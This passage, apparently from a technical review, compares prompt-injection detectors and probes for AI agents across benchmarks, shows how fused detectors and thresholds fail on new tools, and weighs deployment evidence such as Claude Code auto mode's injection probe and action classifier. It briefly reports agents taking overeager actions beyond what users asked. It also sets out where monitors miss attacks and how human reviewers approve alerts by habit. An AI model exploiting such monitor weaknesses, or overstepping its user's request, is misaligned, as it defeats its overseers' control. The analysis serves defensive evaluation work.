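Text detectors transfer badly too. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compares fifteen released detectors on BIPIA, AgentDojo and τ-bench. BIPIA's injections are hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. τ-bench is a set of customer service tasks, here with injections added to product names. The table gives the TPR of four of the detectors at a 1% FPR.

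| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

The rank correlations between datasets were only 0.01 to 0.31, where 1 would mean that the detectors ranked in the same order. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, which explains its lead on that dataset. Horizon-Labs was trained on injections in documents and tool responses, and an audit of that training data found no overlap with the three test sets.

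False alarms were more predictable. The detectors' FPR rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench had a correlation of 0.67. That helps operators, who usually have plenty of harmless traffic and few known attacks.

Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows how two failing detectors can look complementary. ProtectAI v2 flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of indirect injections. A detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. A combined detector that fired when either did would flag at least 82.4% of harmless prompts, and one that required both to fire would catch at most 8% of indirect injections.

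Better training data can remove some shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that read an agent's activations. In the usual test, position in the conversation and text length gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without any activations. Probes with standard training flagged a median of 80% of *clean twins*, which are the same moments in the same tasks without the injection.

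Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and harmless text formatted like an injection to the training data. The share of clean twins flagged fell to 17%, and in applications absent from the training data it fell from 70% to 6%. But at the default threshold, the new probes flagged only 58% of plainly worded attacks in those applications, compared with 95% for the standard probes. The threshold needed checking again for new applications, as it did in the experiments with held-out tools.

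### A fusion rule fixed on old data

A fusion rule has the same problem, because its weights reflect how reliable each detector was on the data used to fit them. Suppose a text detector and a graph detector have independent, normally distributed scores, and a developer fits the best weights on old data. Then new attacks appear that the text detector can't tell from harmless text.

| Detector | AUROC, old data | AUROC, new data |
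|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Graph | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Fitted weights (2 for text, 1 for graph) | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Equal weights | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The fitted rule is now much worse than the graph detector alone, because two-thirds of its weight is on noise. Equal weights would have performed almost as well on the old data, and their performance would have dropped less on the new data. Nothing in either rule indicates that something has gone wrong.

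Smaller errors in the weights are fairly harmless, and matter less than a detector that stops working. If we treat Zavrak's metadata and text scores as independent and normally distributed, weights fitted to the random split give metadata nearly twice the relative weight it should have on new tasks. The combination would still have an AUROC of 0.896 on those tasks, compared with 0.900 for the best weights and 0.891 for text alone.

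Unfamiliar tools can also cause false alerts by shifting a detector's scores. Suppose a harmless session gets log-odds of −3 from a sequence detector and −2.2 from a text detector. Adding them gives an attack probability of about 0.006. If unfamiliar tools raise the first score by 6.5, as in the held-out domains, the probability rises to 0.79 and the operator gets a false alert. Flag-if-either would raise the same alert at a threshold of 0.5, since the sequence detector alone gives a probability of 0.97.

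An operator can use recent unlabelled traffic to reset the alert threshold, but this only controls the number of alerts. When Abbasi and colleagues did this with 200 unlabelled sessions from each new domain, the sequence detector caught 12% to 27% of attacks at 2% prevalence. Restoring the ranking of attacks above benign sessions requires labelled attacks or a rule that anticipates the change. A developer could fit the combination weights on tools, tasks and datasets that neither detector saw in training, and reduce the weight of tool-based scores when coverage is low. None of these experiments tested such a rule on text and graph scores.

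### Evidence from deployment

There appear to be no published field data comparing a combination of text and structural detectors with each detector alone against real attacks. The available evidence covers only part of the question.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest to attack an email assistant. Its detectors' thresholds were set using short, mostly synthetic emails. On 1,000 real workplace emails from Enron, a text classifier raised no false alarms, two activation-based detectors flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and a language model judge flagged 5.0%. Individually, the detectors stayed close to their 5% target, but the stacked ensemble raised too many false alarms to be deployed without recalibration.

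Cunningham and colleagues' jailbreak defence flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a *shadow deployment*, where it scored traffic without acting on it. The number of attacks in that traffic is unknown, so the figure doesn't establish precision or TPR. The system also has no structural detector.

The closest example is a safety system for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A probe scans tool outputs for injections and adds a warning when it finds one. A separate classifier, which is a language model rather than a graph detector, then judges the agent's proposed actions. It receives the user's messages and the tool calls but not the tool outputs, so text planted in those outputs can't reach it directly.

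The action classifier is itself a cascade. A quick yes-or-no check runs first, and the model reasons at length only about actions that the check flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column covers 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the second column gave the true miss rates, the second stage would raise precision from about 0.01 to 0.17. That seems worth the extra misses, especially since a wrongly blocked agent can usually try another approach. But the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Those actions were also cases where the agent overstepped on its own, not attacks.

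Anthropic argues that the two layers together protect better than either alone, because an injection has to get past the probe and then produce an action that looks authorised. This is plausible, but Anthropic reports no test with one layer removed.

Later results don't separate the layers' effects either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate without auto mode's safeguards was only 0.09%, less than one attempt in 720, so the models resisted nearly every attempt on their own. In production sessions that a safety system had flagged for review, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so differences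 in their work could explain some of the gap.

The same article contains a warning about sending alerts to people. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Security analysts may be more careful than these testers, but a reviewer who sees 12 false alerts for every real one could easily start approving them by habit and let through attacks that the detector caught.
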